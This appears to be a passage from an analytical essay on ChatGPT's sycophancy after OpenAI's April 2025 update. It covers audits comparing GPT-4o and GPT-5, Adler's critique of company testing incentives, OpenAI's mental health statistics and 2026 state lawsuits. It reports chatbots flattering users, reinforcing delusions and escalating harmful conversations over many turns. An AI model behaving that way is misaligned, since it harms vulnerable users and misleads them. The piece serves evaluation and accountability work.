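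The grading was rough. The two assistants' scores had a correlation of only 0.21 for sycophancy and 0.09 for harmful advice, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed better on the totals for good and bad behaviour (0.52), so the totals are more trustworthy than the separate rows. The main results hold whichever grader one uses, including GPT-5.

The timing within conversations is perhaps the most useful finding for test designers, because a three-turn test could have rated GPT-4o and GPT-5 about equal. In the app, the two models had similar scores for reinforcing delusions and for escalation over the first few turns, then diverged sharply in the second half. GPT-4o suggested seeking help most at the fourth turn and less after that, while GPT-5 did so more towards the end. One assistant noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help early on and then, at around turn seven, "started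 to escalate rapidly".

Even 20 turns is far fewer than Brooks's 5,000 exchanges, and tests with a simulated user who is willing to be led can't establish a rate for ordinary users. The audit also tested GPT-4o in October 2025, five months after the rollback, so it can't replace a test of the version Brooks used.

### The gap between the API and the app

Kirgis and colleagues used API versions that OpenAI offers to match the models in ChatGPT. GPT-4o nevertheless scored 12.70 for bad behaviour through the API and 7.40 in the app. If the two sets of conversations are independent, the difference of 5.3 has a standard error of about 2, so it is probably real. GPT-5 scored slightly higher for bad behaviour in the app than through the API, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

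The app's system prompt, tools or safety filters might explain the difference. Some of the "GPT-4o" replies in the app may also have come from another model. OpenAI had recently announced that it might send sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this happens through the API. Their results fit this explanation reasonably well. In the app, GPT-4o showed more good behaviour than bad in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis, where such a switch would be most likely, and in none of the five about conspiracies. An assistant grading one of the mania conversations remarked that GPT-4o seemed more like GPT-5. This evidence is circumstantial, but OpenAI could settle the question by publishing which model wrote each reply.

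Adler almost certainly ran his May tests through the API, so the gap between the API and the app bears on his results. GPT-4o's sycophancy score differed by only 0.32 between the two, well within chance. The large gap was in reinforcing delusions, which is closer to Adler's measure of whether a model sides with the user. If switching between models caused that gap, it may not have existed in May, before OpenAI announced the switching. Memory could also have made the app worse than the API for someone like Brooks, but the audit can't test this because it used temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next. An API result from May 2025 could therefore have made the app look worse or better than it was, and correcting it by the October ratio would be a mistake.

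Testing through the API is still worth doing because it is cheap. A sensible check is to type a sample of the same prompts into the app and compare the answers. The tester also has to record the date. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October results for GPT-5 through the API with SpiralBench results from mid-August, using the same 14 openings and GPT-5 as the grader both times. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October the good outweighed the bad by a similar order of magnitude, although the model's name in the API had not changed.

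## Adler's argument about incentives and the record of OpenAI's claims

Almost anyone can afford a 20-cent test, and OpenAI still released HH without running one. Adler made this the centre of a broader argument about AI companies. In Frazier and Adler's conversation, it goes roughly like this:

- The industry, OpenAI included, knew that models can be sycophantic.
- Anthropic had published free tests for it.
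- OpenAI had said it cared about the problem, most obviously in the Model Spec.
- It released the update without testing for it.
- So companies sometimes fail to measure even the risks they understand well, and the public can't rely on them to invest enough in safety voluntarily.

OpenAI has admitted that the test was missing, but the conclusion takes more work, because a company can miss a test for many reasons.

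Adler's main explanation is competition. He argues that no AI company would choose its current safety practices if it didn't have rivals close behind. A company that pauses to solve a problem can't be sure the others will pause too, and if it falls behind, it loses its influence over how AI develops. He calls this "regretful racing". Companies increasingly allow only a few days between finishing a model and releasing it. He would like it to be the norm to wait at least a few weeks, since some tests take that long.

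That explains why a company would skip a three-week test, but not why it would skip one that takes an hour. To explain the latter, Adler also claims that companies sometimes avoid a test because they don't want the result. He compares them with a carmaker that fears the result of the standard American crash test, which drives a car into a wall at 35 miles per hour. The carmaker could run the test at 10 miles per hour and announce that the car was fine, or skip the rollover test and say it had no evidence that the car could roll over. Adler thinks some AI companies do the equivalent, and that "quite a lot of untruth can hide" in a statement that there is no evidence of a problem.

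### When it pays a company not to know

Testing can cost a company more than the price of running the test, because a bad result may delay the launch. Let c be the price of the test, q the probability of a bad result, D the cost of delaying the launch to fix the fault, and L the company's loss from launching with the fault. A company that tests, and delays if the result is bad, loses c + qD on average, while one that doesn't test loses qL. Testing is therefore in the company's interest when q(L − D) is greater than c. For a test as cheap as Adler's, that is roughly whenever L is greater than D.

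Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a launch costs a company $5 million. The company has a financial reason to test if launching a faulty model would cost it $20 million in lost users and bad press. But if the faulty launch would cost it only $1 million, the company is better off financially not knowing about the fault, even if the harm to its users is far greater than $1 million.

This makes HH an awkward example for Adler. Users complained right away and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so the fault hurt the company about as quickly as a fault can. If OpenAI had foreseen this, it would have run the test out of self-interest. The missing test therefore looks more like poor prioritising, or too much faith in the A/B results, than a decision to avoid bad news. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy evaluations and concluded after the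 rollback that it had to speed them up, which supports this reading.

GG, the March version, fits Adler's argument better, because OpenAI restored it even though Altman had in effect called it too sycophantic. The harm from GG mostly happened in private conversations like Allan Brooks's, so at first it did little damage to OpenAI.

Adler also gave a counterexample to his own argument. He told Frazier that OpenAI and Anthropic had both found that their newest models, without safeguards, could help someone with an ordinary science background do more harm with biological or chemical weapons. He added that it wasn't in OpenAI's interest to admit this. So companies do sometimes look for bad news and publish it, at least for the risks they take most seriously.

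Commercial pressure is easier to see in how OpenAI handled the warnings it had. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team by April 2025. The Model Behavior team thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Both faults could well raise that rate, and OpenAI launched HH anyway. A poor score on a sycophancy test might have carried more weight than the team's impressions, but OpenAI would still have had to put it ahead of good usage numbers.

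Something similar happened after OpenAI's research with MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers considered encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break, but weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI didn't return to the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm. This is decent evidence that it was hard to get safety proposals adopted inside OpenAI, though the doubts about the study may have been sincere.

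One company's failure with one risk can't show that the whole industry behaves this way. Adler offered more examples in a New York Times essay in October 2025, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted in edited form as *Moral hazard*. In that version, he wrote that xAI had published its safety framework late, that Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeared to have broken promises to release safety-test data before major launches, and that Anthropic had softened its commitments. These examples mostly concern publishing results and keeping promises. They support his view that companies fall short under pressure, but they don't show that companies avoid tests for fear of what they would find.

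The case for outside rules also depends on whether regulators would choose better tests than the companies do. A rule written in 2024 could easily have left out sycophancy too. Adler hoped OpenAI would have an evaluation for every goal in its Model Spec. That approach would partly solve this problem, because a company would have to test whatever it says its model does, and nobody would need to predict the next fault.

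### The case for OpenAI

Three days after its short first statement, OpenAI chose to publish a much fuller one, admitting that it had no sycophancy evaluation, that it had launched the update despite its testers' doubts, and that launching was the wrong decision. A company bent on hiding its mistakes would not have made these admissions. OpenAI also had a good reason to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since a thumbs-down can reveal faults that the company's own tests miss.

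OpenAI also wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. This supports the view that the failure was an oversight, but the company had earlier warnings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2020 its staff were already debating how emotionally dependent people had become on Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, told the reporters that some of the later harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance.

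Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, thought the backlash reasonable but complained that people refuse to understand how "messy and crucial" reinforcement learning from human feedback is. He also wrote in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) that the episode was far from just a problem of training method. If he is right, OpenAI could not have solved the problem just by dropping one reward signal. That is a good excuse for accidentally training a sycophantic model, but measuring how sycophantic a model is is much easier, so it is a poor excuse for not having done that.

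### "Prove it"

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" with ChatGPT and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler replied in a New York Times essay. He had led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, when his team found that one customer's role-playing game was producing large amounts of sexual content, some of it involving children. In one analysis, more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly lewd. OpenAI banned erotic uses after months of debate. According to DT Next, Adler's main worry was how intensely some users were attached to chatbots, rather than the erotica itself.

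Adler therefore wanted evidence that the danger had passed. "People deserve more than just a company's word that it has addressed safety issues," he wrote, in a passage Tangermann quotes in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*.

The same week, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users showed signs of trouble and how much the company's October update to GPT-5 had helped. It uses "undesired" for replies that fall short of the company's own guidelines.

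| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Undesired replies in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | −65% | −65% | about −80% |
| Undesired replies as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | −39% | −52% | −42% |
| Passes on an automated test, August's GPT-5 → new GPT-5 | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

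The suicide figure in the top row includes only users whose conversations contain explicit indicators of planning or intent. Of 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million.

Adler called the release a "great first step" but objected that OpenAI gave the rates "without comparison to rates from the past few months". He was right about the top row, which can't show whether fewer users were in trouble than in the spring. OpenAI did compare models in the other rows, so it had offered some evidence of progress.

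But that evidence is weaker than it looks. OpenAI did not give the starting rate for the 65% reduction, so it could mean a fall from 60% of replies to 21%, or from 3% to about 1%. Only the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, the model Brooks had used, and they found the smallest improvement in every column. On the automated test for psychosis and mania, failures fell 89%, from 73% to 8%, compared with the clinicians' 39% reduction. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so their ratings are rough too.

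OpenAI's methods are another reason to discount the automated results. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card (the public report on the model's safety testing), OpenAI said it had built the new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases its existing models handled badly. It also used the same written guidelines to teach the model and to track its performance. This is a sensible way to fix known faults, but the results are weaker evidence about faults the guidelines leave out.

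A comparison over time would be harder to produce than Adler's complaint suggests, because small classifier errors matter at rates this low. If the classifier wrongly flagged two users in every 10,000 and missed nobody, the true rate for psychosis and mania would be 0.05% rather than 0.07%. A slightly stricter classifier the next month could then make it seem that users had improved. OpenAI warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. It could address this by running the same classifier on a sample of older conversations, if it still has them.

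Adler asked for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps quarterly, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety problems. He conceded that such reports are imperfect and thought laws might be needed as well.

### What a company can see in its own traffic

A 2026 Anthropic study comes closer to what Adler had in mind. It examined how people ask Anthropic's model Claude for personal guidance in 37,657 conversations, sorted into nine topics. Anthropic used a classifier to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to the passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

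An outsider could not have produced these numbers. Adler could have thought to write a script about spirituality, but he couldn't have known which topics people raise or how often Claude gives way on each. If Anthropic had published only the overall 9%, readers would not have seen the problem.

Readers still have to trust Anthropic's figures, since nobody outside the company can rerun its classifier on the same conversations. They also can't use the figures to judge whether Claude is less sycophantic than ChatGPT, because OpenAI has not published results from the same classifier on similar conversations. But the figures show that a company can measure sycophancy in ordinary use and publish an unflattering result, which is most of what Adler was asking for.

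Hospitals could supply another kind of evidence, independent of the companies. Adler suggested to Frazier that psychiatric facilities collect data on how often chatbots play a part in their patients' illnesses.

### OpenAI's promises since May 2025

OpenAI has kept its promise to start measuring sycophancy. Its system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so a good result on a similar score is partly to be expected. The audit by Kirgis and colleagues found about half as much sycophancy in GPT-5 as in GPT-4o in the app, so the improvement is probably real, though perhaps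 smaller than OpenAI's figures suggest. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future releases.

Outside experts also found GPT-5 safer. A Stanford team compared it with GPT-4o in October 2025 and found it better at detecting mental health problems, but the team's director, Nina Vasan, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, based on its own test on suicide and self-harm, so both findings could be true.

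Other promises are almost impossible to check from outside. OpenAI said that behaviour problems could now block a launch, but the public would rarely hear about a launch that didn't happen. It promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", so launching a model without one wouldn't necessarily break the promise. It also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback, but nobody outside the company can see how much weight it gives.

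In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can pursue growth without making its model more sycophantic, but the same pressure helped HH pass its review. Turley's announcement is probably the best evidence for Adler's view of competition, and it became public only because employees talked to reporters.

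Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* described OpenAI's retreat from its plan for erotica in March 2026. The plan had prompted Adler's essay, but dropping the plan doesn't answer the question Adler raised, which was whether OpenAI had fixed the mental health problems that Altman said it had mitigated.

On 14 October 2026, exactly a year after Altman's announcement, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violent attacks. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections"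 and that no system can be perfect. Florida had already sued in June.

AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the states are relying on consumer protection law and accuse OpenAI of deceiving adults as well as hurting children. A court could therefore examine whether the company's safety claims are accurate, and it can order OpenAI to hand over internal test results and messages that no outside tester could get.

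These are allegations, and the public evidence about the April update doesn't fully support the word "engineered". OpenAI trained the model partly on what users liked, and launched it because users liked it, but nothing published so far shows that anyone there intended to make it sycophantic. The decision to restore GG may be harder to defend, since Altman had publicly acknowledged the problem by then.
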